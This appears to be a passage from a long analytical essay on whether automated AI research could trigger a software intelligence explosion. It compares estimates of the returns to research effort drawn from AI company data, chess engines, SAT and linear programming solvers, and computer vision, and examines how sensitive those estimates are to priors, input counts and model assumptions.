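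To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the companies' response should show how readily they substituted one for the other. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of computing per employee on the logarithm of the price of labour relative to computing, and found a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so the threshold is r = 1.

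An alternative version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to the scale of the newest models, which have grown enormously. This version therefore divides research computing by the computing needed for a full training run. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and computing took a growing share of spending, as one would expect if researchers and experiments were complements. The resulting elasticity of substitution is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

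The data can't show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing over time. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training computing on both sides of the regression, so the close fit of the frontier version, which explains 98 per cent of the variation, is partly automatic. The estimate near zero shows only that staff numbers hardly varied with relative prices after allowing for the size of training runs.

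The estimate based on raw computing power is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moved the elasticity from above one to below one. Some adjustment to the price makes sense because better software lets researchers do more with each hour on a chip, so the effective price of computing has fallen faster than rental prices. If the price fell further, the same shift from staff to computing implies a lower elasticity.

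Evidence from the wider economy suggests that researchers and research capital, which includes laboratories, equipment and computers, are complements. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between the two, using American data from 1968 to 2019 with patent applications as the measure of research output. This estimate is a closer match for AI than the factory estimates people often cite in this debate, though American research overall may still be a poor guide to AI.

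### How high is the ceiling?

If labour and computing are complements, computing limits how much research could speed up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit by giving the two inputs equal weight and letting labour grow indefinitely. The limit is 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting pace.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with fixed computing power |
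|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | about 1,000-fold |

The range found by Growiec and colleagues corresponds to a maximum of 5-fold to 16-fold. Forethought considers a maximum below 10-fold implausible and doubts that it is even as low as 30-fold, because unlimited clever labour could save computing power in many ways, such as designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every layer of the software. It therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and one. This estimate is inferred from a guess about the maximum, though the guess draws on conversations with AI researchers.

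It also argues that differences within this range matter little in the early stages, but by the same formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold if the elasticity is one and about 10-fold if it is 0.83.

Forethought gives better reasons not to rely on the economic estimates at all. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while the forecasts apply them to changes of many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might also become cleverer and think faster. Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because people reorganise production around whatever is abundant. AI researchers might do this within days or weeks.

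### Making experiments cheaper

Researchers could also run more experiments on the same chips. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale predicts what will happen at full scale, researchers can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same computing power. But a fixed saving like this only raises the limit. To remove that limit, researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of their computing power.

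The Transformer shows why that could be difficult. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, so a small enough experiment would have badly understated its value. Researchers can sometimes measure how an advantage grows with scale and project the trend, but only if their experiments cover a wide enough range of sizes.

Better software may also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Suppose that doubling efficiency halves the computing power needed to run both an AI researcher and an experiment. The same chips can then run twice as many of each, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, as in the original threshold argument. This holds only if the two savings keep pace with each other. AI researchers mostly depend on how efficiently trained models run, whereas many experiments involve training,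 and if labour and experiments are complements, the slower improvement limits the whole process.

Whitfill and Wu counter in their frontier version that if companies use each gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, an experiment at the new frontier uses as much computing power as before. However, a company could hold the capability of its test models fixed for a while, so that its experiments need less computing power. It is an open question whether the company would still learn what it needs from them.

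Forethought adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the most extreme form of complementarity. It is weaker evidence against milder forms, because the number of researchers grew quickly during those years and some of the measured progress came from older ideas, such as the Transformer, becoming more valuable as training runs grew.

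### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimate of r from Cunningham and colleagues is even simpler than Ho and Whitfill's. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental computing each triple every year. The spending shares then don't affect the result, and r is ln 3 / ln 3, or one.

They use this to ask whether today's AI, which does only part of the research, already helps enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Across existing models, the score tends to be about 6.5 points higher when training computing is multiplied by e (about 2.7). If efficiency has the same effect as computing, a one-point rise in the score takes 1/6.5, or about 0.15, log points of efficiency. With r at one, that requires about 15 per cent more research effort. So for progress to sustain itself without more people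 or chips, each new point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent per point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

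The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. It also covers only labour, which is one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, making it four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, or only 3 per cent per point.

But the 15 per cent threshold depends on r. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7 per cent, which is below 9 per cent. An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest point, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains per point to be rising. The comparison is therefore evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out the loop soon becoming strong enough.

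### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli also starts from partly automated research, so his model requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough, in addition to the usual condition that r > 1.

Research tasks are complements in the model, so the tasks left to people limit the pace of the whole process. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, so halving the share of tasks left to people raises this limit about sixfold. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

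Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, a weighted average of four published rates. The falling cost of running openly available models gets half the weight. The other half is split equally among the rates of efficiency growth in training language models, in training computer vision models, and the 9 per cent a year that excludes all gains that depend on scale. He estimates that staff grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the return to efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

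Small changes in the assumptions can move this figure to either side of the threshold. Leaving out the 9 per cent rate, which is too strict, and dividing its weight between the other two training rates raises the result to 1.24. Using Ho and Whitfill's 1.15 for staff and computing power combined lowers it to 0.80.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. In METR's data from January 2026, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining research work. The resulting return to capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.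 But the 60 per cent figure is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR's tasks have a clear goal and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of his six inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
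| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. The rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Both conditions held in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

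But the model leaves out experimental computing. Including it in the Cobb–Douglas form would mean dividing efficiency growth by 1.15 and multiplying the result by one-third, which gives a return to efficiency of about 0.27. That would change the outcome more than most of the uncertainty the simulation covers.

### What the companies don't publish

Company accounts cover much that paper counts miss, but they leave out academic research, and the companies disclose little of what the method needs.

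Headcounts include sales and office staff, who may have grown faster than researchers. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23 per cent a year, while total staff at the leading companies more than doubles. If research staff at the leading companies also grew by 23 per cent a year, his return to efficiency would be 4.4 instead of 1.07. Ho and Whitfill's r would rise only from 0.96 to 1.18, because their average gives most of the weight to computing.

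Spending shares are just as hard to find. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. It is also unclear what companies mean by "research" computing. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use computing to try out ideas, generate artificial data and train models they never release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such work took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

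This is hard to reconcile with the reported ratio of one dollar spent on research for every three on training, unless much of the spending counted as training was really for experiments. If so, Ho and Whitfill give computing too little weight. If nine-tenths of the combined $4 billion had gone to experiments, computing's share would be about 84 per cent, and r with fixed computing power would be about 0.14.

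The least visible input is the computing that companies use to run AI agents on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth raised agents' share of research spending from 0.05 to 5 per cent, it added only about 5 per cent to research input. If the share rose from 0.3 to 30 per cent, the growth added about 40 per cent, and estimates of r that leave out agents' computing will be too high for those months.

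The most direct solution would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey of research managers, asking how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. Their answers would give rough elasticities without assuming that companies spend their money optimally, though few managers could say what they would do with a thousand times as many researchers.

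## How the fields compare and whether solvers and chess tell us about machine learning

Estimates of r based on company accounts are close to one, while most of those based on publications are higher. The table lists them with the underlying growth rates. For the four fields in which Erdil and colleagues counted authors, input growth is efficiency growth divided by the naive estimate. For linear programming, that is 11/1.51, or about 7 per cent a year. The rates are continuously compounded, so a quantity that grows at 69 per cent a year doubles every year.

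| Field | Years | Efficiency in | Efficiency growth per year | Research input | Input growth per year | Naive r | Central r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | about 2013–2023 | running | 55% | tests | 23% | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | running | 11% | authors | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | running | 35% | authors | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
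| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | samples | 76% | authors | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | training | 92% | authors | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Language models | 2012–2023 | training | about 100% | papers | 50–60% | not published | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| OpenAI | since 2022 | training | 110% | staff and computing | 115% | 0.96 | 0.96 | not published |
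| Leading AI companies | since 2022 | mostly running | 92% | staff | 86% | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

SAT solvers have the highest r, yet their efficiency grew little more than a third as fast as that of image classifiers. Their r is high because few people joined the field. Dividing the SAT solvers' efficiency growth by the growth of the vision community would give an r of 0.54, and dividing vision's efficiency growth by the growth of the SAT community would give 11. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since SAT solvers would presumably have improved faster if many more researchers had joined. But r depends as much on the growth of the research community as on the growth of efficiency, and analysts usually know less about the research community.

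Fields with similar values of r can also progress at very different speeds. Linear programming has an r of 1.08, and Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for the leading AI companies. At the growth rates in the table, ten years of research make linear programming solvers three times as efficient and AI systems about ten thousand times as efficient. The two values are close because r measures how much progress came with each doubling of effort, whether the doubling took nine months or nine years.

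Two estimates for the same field can differ as much as estimates for different fields. Language models have an r of 1.89 when analysts measure research effort by counting papers and 0.96 when they measure it by OpenAI's staff and computing, although efficiency grows at nearly the same rate in both calculations.

### Faster-growing fields improved faster

If research effort drives progress and r is similar across fields, fields whose communities grew faster should also have improved faster. The four fields with author counts fit this pattern. Linear programming had the slowest growth in both authors and efficiency, followed by SAT solvers, reinforcement learning and vision.

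A straight line through these four points has a slope of about 1.3, so an extra 10 percentage points of growth in authors goes with an extra 13 points of growth in efficiency. If growth is steady, the slope is another estimate of r. The estimate rises to about 1.5 if SAT solvers improved only 20-fold in twenty years, as the hardware tests on linear programming code suggest.

Four data points are weak evidence, especially when they measure three kinds of efficiency. The causation may also run the other way, because fast progress attracts researchers. The line also predicts efficiency growth of 13 per cent a year in a field whose research community isn't growing, or 2 per cent with the slower rate for SAT solvers. In the Jones model, growth without a growing research community must fade. Either these fields were still using up easy improvements, or something besides the number of authors was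 driving progress.

### Reasons to take chess and solvers seriously

Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are the best. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats vision as more relevant to the most advanced AI than chess, reinforcement learning or either kind of solver. Which view is right depends largely on how much the true r varies between fields.

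Stockfish's standard error is about 18 per cent of its r. If r typically differs by 50 per cent from one branch of software to another, even a perfect measurement for chess would leave an uncertainty of about 50 per cent for AI. The vision estimate, with an error of roughly a third, would then be the better guide to vision and perhaps to related fields. If r hardly varies between branches, Stockfish is the better guide to all of them, including vision.

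We can't tell from the estimates whether r is the same in every field. The intervals for Stockfish, linear programming, reinforcement learning and vision all include every value from 0.82 to 1.07, so these four fields could share a single r. But the intervals are so wide that r could also differ between them by a factor of two. The interval for SAT solvers doesn't overlap with the one for Stockfish, but the SAT interval depends on a doubtful rate of progress.

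One advantage of the chess and solver estimates is that, unlike those for vision and reinforcement learning, they concern runtime efficiency, which the threshold argument requires.

Evidence from solvers and chess also helps us avoid generalising from a single boom. The vision data begin in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and the reinforcement learning data begin with DQN in 2015, so both series start just as a new method had opened up many improvements. The solver data cover about twenty years in fields that were already established. Eth and Davidson give a related reason for looking at algorithms in general, which is that AI might one day shift to a very different approach, making the record of deep learning a poor guide.

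Chess is perhaps most useful as a test of the method. Stockfish is the only one of these programs with enough data to compare the naive estimate with a full fit, and the naive estimate was 2.9 times too high. An error of the same size would mean that r is really 0.5 for vision and 1.4 for SAT solvers. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error elsewhere, but Stockfish's error arose partly because the record began with the first years of a new way of working, which is also true of vision. The Bayesian method did little to correct for this, since its medians for vision and reinforcement learning are almost the same as the naive estimates.

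### Where the analogy is weak

A better SAT solver solves the same kind of formula in less time, whereas a better AI system often does something that no earlier system could do at a reasonable cost. Eth and Davidson think these new capabilities have probably mattered more than doing old tasks more cheaply, and note that developers are generally more excited by a more powerful model than by a cheaper one. Solver research produces few comparable new capabilities, so an r estimated from solvers leaves out what may be the larger part of progress in AI.

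Chess is somewhat closer to machine learning. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) distinguishes algorithms for exactly defined problems with provably correct answers from benchmarks such as chess ratings, which only measure whether a program does better than before. SAT solving and linear programming belong to the first group, while most of machine learning resembles chess.

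The speed of progress also depends on the size of the problem. For nearest-neighbour search, Sherry and Thompson calculate that better algorithms brought a 15-fold gain with a hundred data points and about a 4 million-fold gain with a hundred million. A field's growth rate is therefore an average over the problem sizes the analyst chose. With larger computers, people attempt larger problems, where newer algorithms have a bigger advantage.

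This makes it risky to apply any of the historical estimates to a fixed stock of computers. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware because nobody had tried to design algorithms for that scale before. Without new hardware, these easy improvements would run out, and progress could get harder much faster than it did in the past. The objection applies to solvers as well as to AI.

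Old and new fields also differ in how narrowly analysts counted research effort. The count for SAT solvers covers every method, while the count for vision covers only deep learning. As an invented example, suppose that vision research as a whole grew by 15 per cent a year, while deep learning rose from 2 to 50 per cent of it over ten years. The narrow count would then have grown by 47 per cent a year, and the same progress would give an r only about a third as high as the broad count would. This difference in counting makes the r of SAT solvers look high relative to that of vision.

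Finally, solvers and Stockfish don't do research to improve themselves, but this doesn't make chess a worse source than vision. Image classifiers don't do AI research either, and neither did most language models in the period behind the estimate of 1.89. r is meant to describe how hard further progress is for a given amount of research, whoever does it. Without a feedback loop, though, none of these historical fields can show whether AI systems doing research face the same returns as human researchers.

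### What broader surveys found

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on SAT solvers, game-playing programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, better algorithms typically contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Grace wanted to learn what progress might look like once AI research itself was a matter of improving algorithms, but the report contains no estimates of r because inputs were too hard to measure. Even when a chess program has a single author, it is unclear how much time that person spent on it or how many of its ideas came from others.

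Grace's report contains direct measurements of SAT solvers, which Erdil and colleagues lacked. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests, using three competitions between 2007 and 2011. The time needed fell by an average of 35 per cent over two years, so efficiency doubled about every 3.2 years instead of every two. With author growth of 8 per cent a year, the naive estimate of r falls from 4.17 to 2.6. Grace's summary for all types of problem gives slower progress, at 5 to 15 per cent a year, which would put r between 0.6 and 1.7.

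These figures have their own faults. The 2011 competition used newer computers, which exaggerates software progress, while Grace's averaging tends to understate it. Progress was also nearly three times as fast in the second two years as in the first two. But the competition results still support the suspicion that the published r for SAT solvers is much too high.

The estimate of r again depends heavily on the choice of problems. Solving time fell by 9 per cent a year on problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24 per cent a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. With the same growth in authors, r would be about 1.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second.

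Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades before Grace's report, and roughly half of that came from hardware. By the Stockfish developers' formula, the remaining 25 points would correspond to an efficiency gain of about 17 per cent a year. Stockfish's efficiency has grown about three times as fast, so the best-documented chess engine is not typical. Its developers test on a large scale, which helps explain both why it has progressed so quickly and why its data are so good.

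Sherry and Thompson's survey is much broader. They identified 113 "families" of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They recorded every improvement in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and converted these into average rates of improvement for three problem sizes. Eth and Davidson combined the rate for the largest size with an estimate that research input grew about 7 per cent a year, based on American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The last column applies their calculation to the other two sizes.

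| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% | 0.9 |
| One million | 15% | 30% | 2.1 |
| One billion | 28% | 43% | 4 |

Eth and Davidson advise taking their figure of 4 "with an especially large grain of salt". Few programmers design new algorithms, so the input is a very loose measure of research on algorithms. The table gives another reason for caution, because the estimate falls below one for small problems even though the research was the same.

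The families also vary widely around the median. Almost half had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. A naive r would be near zero for the first group and in the hundreds for the second. Some of the families that did not improve had already reached the mathematical limit, and others may have attracted little research. We can infer little about AI from either kind, because there is no sign that AI researchers are near a limit or have lost interest.

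Sherry and Thompson studied how algorithms scale in the worst case, so their survey can miss improvements in practical speed, such as most of the ninefold gain in linear programming. It also leaves out approximate methods, which include nearly all of machine learning. The survey is therefore good evidence that rates of progress vary widely, but weak evidence about the rate to expect in AI.

### Fields with good data may not be typical

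The best-known history of algorithmic progress concerns linear programming. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson point out that the evidence for this came only from linear solvers.

Much of that evidence comes from Robert Bixby, who helped develop two of the leading solvers. Grace reports his finding that algorithms for one type of linear program became 3,300 times as fast by about 2004, while hardware became 1,600 times as fast. From 2004 to 2011, the algorithms barely improved. If the first gain took about sixteen years and the number of authors grew at its later average rate, an analyst writing in 2004 would have found a naive r of about 7. An analyst with only the next seven years of data would have found an r near zero.

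Bixby's test problems may also have favoured large gains. To compare versions of the solver CPLEX, he started with a library of 2,791 mixed-integer problems and removed many that were too easy but only a few that were too hard. Harder problems tend to gain more from better software.

Grace recommends relying more on competitions and other tests planned in advance than on examples chosen afterwards. Chosen examples can exaggerate progress. One set of SAT problems, which a researcher selected to illustrate the field's progress, includes a formula that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Some of that 180,000-fold improvement may come from faster computers, but it is far larger than the gains in the competition results.

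It is less clear that choosing fast-moving fields makes r too high, because rapid progress also attracts researchers, which raises the denominator of r. Vision, for example, has the fastest growth in both efficiency and authors among the fields with author counts. The bias would be clearer if analysts favoured fields with a lot of progress per researcher. SAT solving may be such a field, since it became known for solving problems that seemed hopeless in theory.

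The need for data creates a different bias. In a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues say they chose their cases mainly by whether they could match a measure of progress with a measure of the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light because it depended on work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up all that work.

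Analysts can plausibly count the research effort that goes into SAT solvers because most of the people who improve them publish on SAT solving. The effort behind language models is harder to count, as it is for lighting, because language models also depend on faster chips, ideas from other branches of AI and data that thousands of people have written or checked. The cleanest estimates are therefore likely to come from fields that are more self-contained than AI.

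### Why agreement between the fields proves little

All four estimates based on the number of authors have a median above one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because Erdil and colleagues used the same database, model and prior for all four. If the number of authors measures effort poorly, it does so in every field. The later estimates for vision and language models use the same database and method, but with the number of papers instead of authors.

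The most obvious omission from all these counts is computing power. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, discusses why software and hardware have improved at similar rates in many areas. One possible explanation is that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers become fast enough. If so, some of the progress that analysts credit to additional researchers came from better hardware.

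Including hardware would change the comparison between fields as well as the level of r. Suppose that the computing power available for research doubled every two years in each field, and give it the same weight as the number of authors:

| Field | Naive r, authors only | Naive r, authors and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| SAT solvers | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.9 |
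| Computer vision | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The estimates for solvers fall by more than 60 per cent because computing power grew much faster than the number of authors, while those for machine learning rise slightly because the number of authors grew faster. In practice, machine learning researchers also spent far more on computers. If their computing power grew fourfold a year, as it did for training language models, r would be about 0.8 for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for vision. SAT solvers, at 1.6, would then have the highest r again. Nobody knows the right weights, so the ranking of the fields is uncertain, but under both assumptions the estimates are no longer all above one.

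Researchers could test Hanson's explanation that hardware drives progress in software. Single processor cores have improved more slowly in recent years, while computers that do many calculations in parallel have continued to improve quickly. If Hanson is right, algorithms that run in parallel should keep improving at the old rate, and other algorithms should improve more slowly. Linear programming fits this prediction so far. Its progress nearly stopped in the years after 2004, and the fastest recent gains have come from solvers designed for graphics processors. But the same pattern would appear if the field had used up its easy improvements and then found a new method.

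## What the wide intervals can and cannot support

A 90 per cent interval gives a range of plausible values for r, but the threshold argument depends on the probability that r exceeds 1. Although Erdil and colleagues don't state this probability, readers can estimate it by interpolating between the five percentiles published for each field with an author count. In computer vision, for example, the 5th percentile is 0.82 and the 25th is 1.24. On a logarithmic scale, 1 lies almost halfway between these values, at about the 15th percentile, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is about 85 per cent.

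| | Middle half of the distribution | 90% interval | Probability that r exceeds one (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | 0.26 to 3.9 | 0.027 to 37.5 | 50% |
| SAT solvers | 2.64 to 4.23 | 1.28 to 6.90 | above 95% |
| Computer vision | 1.24 to 1.60 | 0.82 to 2.42 | about 85% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.10 to 2.01 | 0.46 to 3.67 | about 77% |
| Linear programming | 0.68 to 1.51 | 0.25 to 3.10 | about 54% |
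| Stockfish | 0.72 to 0.93 | 0.58 to 1.07 | about 12% |

The Stockfish row assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of 0.15. Other interpolation methods raise the figure for vision to as much as 88 per cent and change the figures for reinforcement learning and linear programming by about one percentage point.

Later estimates based on papers give similar results. By the same method, Ho and Whitfill's percentiles imply a probability above 95 per cent for language models and about 75 per cent for vision. Their interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

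The first row of the table shows how much a single growth rate can narrow the interval. Before the update, the top of the interval was about 1,400 times the bottom. Afterwards it was 13 times the bottom in linear programming, 8 times in reinforcement learning, 5 times for SAT solvers and 3 times in vision. But a narrower interval doesn't always make it clearer whether r exceeds one. For linear programming, the probability that it does rose only from 50 to 54 per cent, because the distribution narrowed around a value close to one.

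The prior gave even odds that r was above one, so the odds after the update show how strongly the data favour an r above one: about 6 to 1 in vision, 3.4 to 1 in reinforcement learning and 1.2 to 1 in linear programming. A reader impressed by the low r of the whole economy might instead start with a 20 per cent chance that r exceeds one. The same evidence would raise that to about 60 per cent for vision, 46 per cent for reinforcement learning and 23 per cent for linear programming. These results are approximate, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how the prior spreads its probability among the values above one and among those below it.

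### When an interval contains one

All the intervals in the table except the one for SAT solvers include r = 1, but an interval can include that value even when r is probably above it. For vision, nearly six times as much probability lies above one as below it, whereas for Stockfish most of the probability lies below one.

Whether an interval contains one depends as much on its width as on the true value of r. If the intervals stayed as wide in proportion to their medians, the median would have to be at least about 1.7 for vision, 2.8 for reinforcement learning and 3.6 for linear programming for the whole interval to lie above one. So even if r were 1.5 in all three fields, which is high enough for acceleration in the simple model, these methods would normally produce intervals that contain one.

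Erdil and colleagues describe their Stockfish estimate of r as significantly greater than zero but not significantly less than one. That result doesn't show that progress in chess won't slow down, just as an r that isn't significantly above one doesn't show that progress in vision must slow down.

Epoch AI's article does not call any of the four Bayesian medians significantly above one, although the paper's 90 per cent interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28. The disagreement may only be about how strict the test should be. Extrapolating below the published percentiles gives a 2 or 3 per cent probability that r is below one for SAT solvers, so a 95 per cent interval would start very close to one.

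### How much the prior matters

Erdil and colleagues warn that, with only one observation, their credible intervals don't capture all the uncertainty about r. One reason is the prior, especially its assumption about how fast a field was progressing when the record began.

The constant θ sets this pace, but which values of θ are plausible depends on the units of time, efficiency and research input. Erdil and colleagues set efficiency and research input to one at the start of each record. They chose the unit of time so that, before the update, a typical field starts at the pace its growing inputs can sustain. If research input grows by 10 per cent a year and r is 2, for example, that pace is 20 per cent a year.

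A field that starts faster than this is using up a stock of easy improvements, so its average growth exaggerates r. Suppose that it starts at m times its sustainable pace and that research input grows steadily. Without noise, the Jones model gives

A^β = 1 + m(e^(λ g_I T) − 1)

where T is the length of the record in years and A is efficiency at the end of it, relative to the start. At m = 1, the equation gives exactly the naive estimate. The table shows r for other starting speeds, with λ set to one.

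| Field | m = 1/3 (slow start) | m = 1 (naive estimate) | m = 3 (fast start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| SAT solvers | 7.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Linear programming | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The estimate for vision changes least because the field's author count grew about 600-fold over the period studied, so the starting pace has little effect on the result. In the other fields, the count grew only four- to sixfold.

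The published intervals partly allow for such starts. The prior assigns a probability of roughly 20 per cent to a start more than three times as fast as the sustainable pace, and about the same to one less than a third as fast. But with the fitted exponents, Stockfish started at more than eight times its sustainable pace, and the prior assigns only about 7 per cent to a start that fast. If new methods usually bring a burst of easy progress, and analysts usually start their records when a new method arrives, this prior gives too much weight to high values of r.

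### Errors in the count of research effort

The naive estimate is inversely proportional to the growth of research input. If the number of people working on SAT solvers had doubled every four years instead of every eight, the naive estimate would fall from 4.2 to 2.1. To see what such an error does to the probabilities, one can divide every published percentile by the same factor:

| Field | As published | If input grew 1.5 times as fast | If input grew twice as fast |
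|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | above 95% | 91% | 83% |
| Computer vision | 85% | 40% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 54% | 25% |
| Linear programming | 54% | 25% | 17% |

Vision has the narrowest interval of the four, and its probability falls the most. Half of its distribution lies between 1.24 and 1.60, so a modest change in the input moves most of the distribution below one. An input error of this size is quite possible. If computing power for vision research grew fourfold a year and had the same weight as authors, research input would have grown about 1.6 times as fast as the author count.

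The estimate of r could also be too low, since a count of all vision research would probably have grown more slowly than the count for deep learning. Halving input growth would double r.

Ideally, we would use the data to choose the best measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum standard: a model that includes the chosen measure should fit the data significantly better than one in which effort has no effect. Stockfish's test count meets this standard, but their measure of American research does not. Nobody can run the test for the other four fields, because each has only a single growth rate, which leaves nothing to compare.

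### Errors in the model

The percentiles also assume that the Jones model is correct. For Stockfish, the naive estimate was 2.9 times as high as the fitted one, mainly because progress slowed over the period covered by the data. The last column of the next table shows what would happen if the other fields' naive estimates were too high by the same factor. The columns for the fast start and the doubled input growth also begin from the naive estimates.

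| Field | Median r (90% interval) | Naive r | Fast start (m = 3, λ = 1) | Input growth doubled | Same overshoot as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

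Only the estimate for SAT solvers stays above one in every column, and it depends on the doubtful assumption that their efficiency doubled every two years. With the slower rate suggested by the hardware tests on linear programming code, the naive estimate is about 1.8, and either of the last two corrections would bring it below one.

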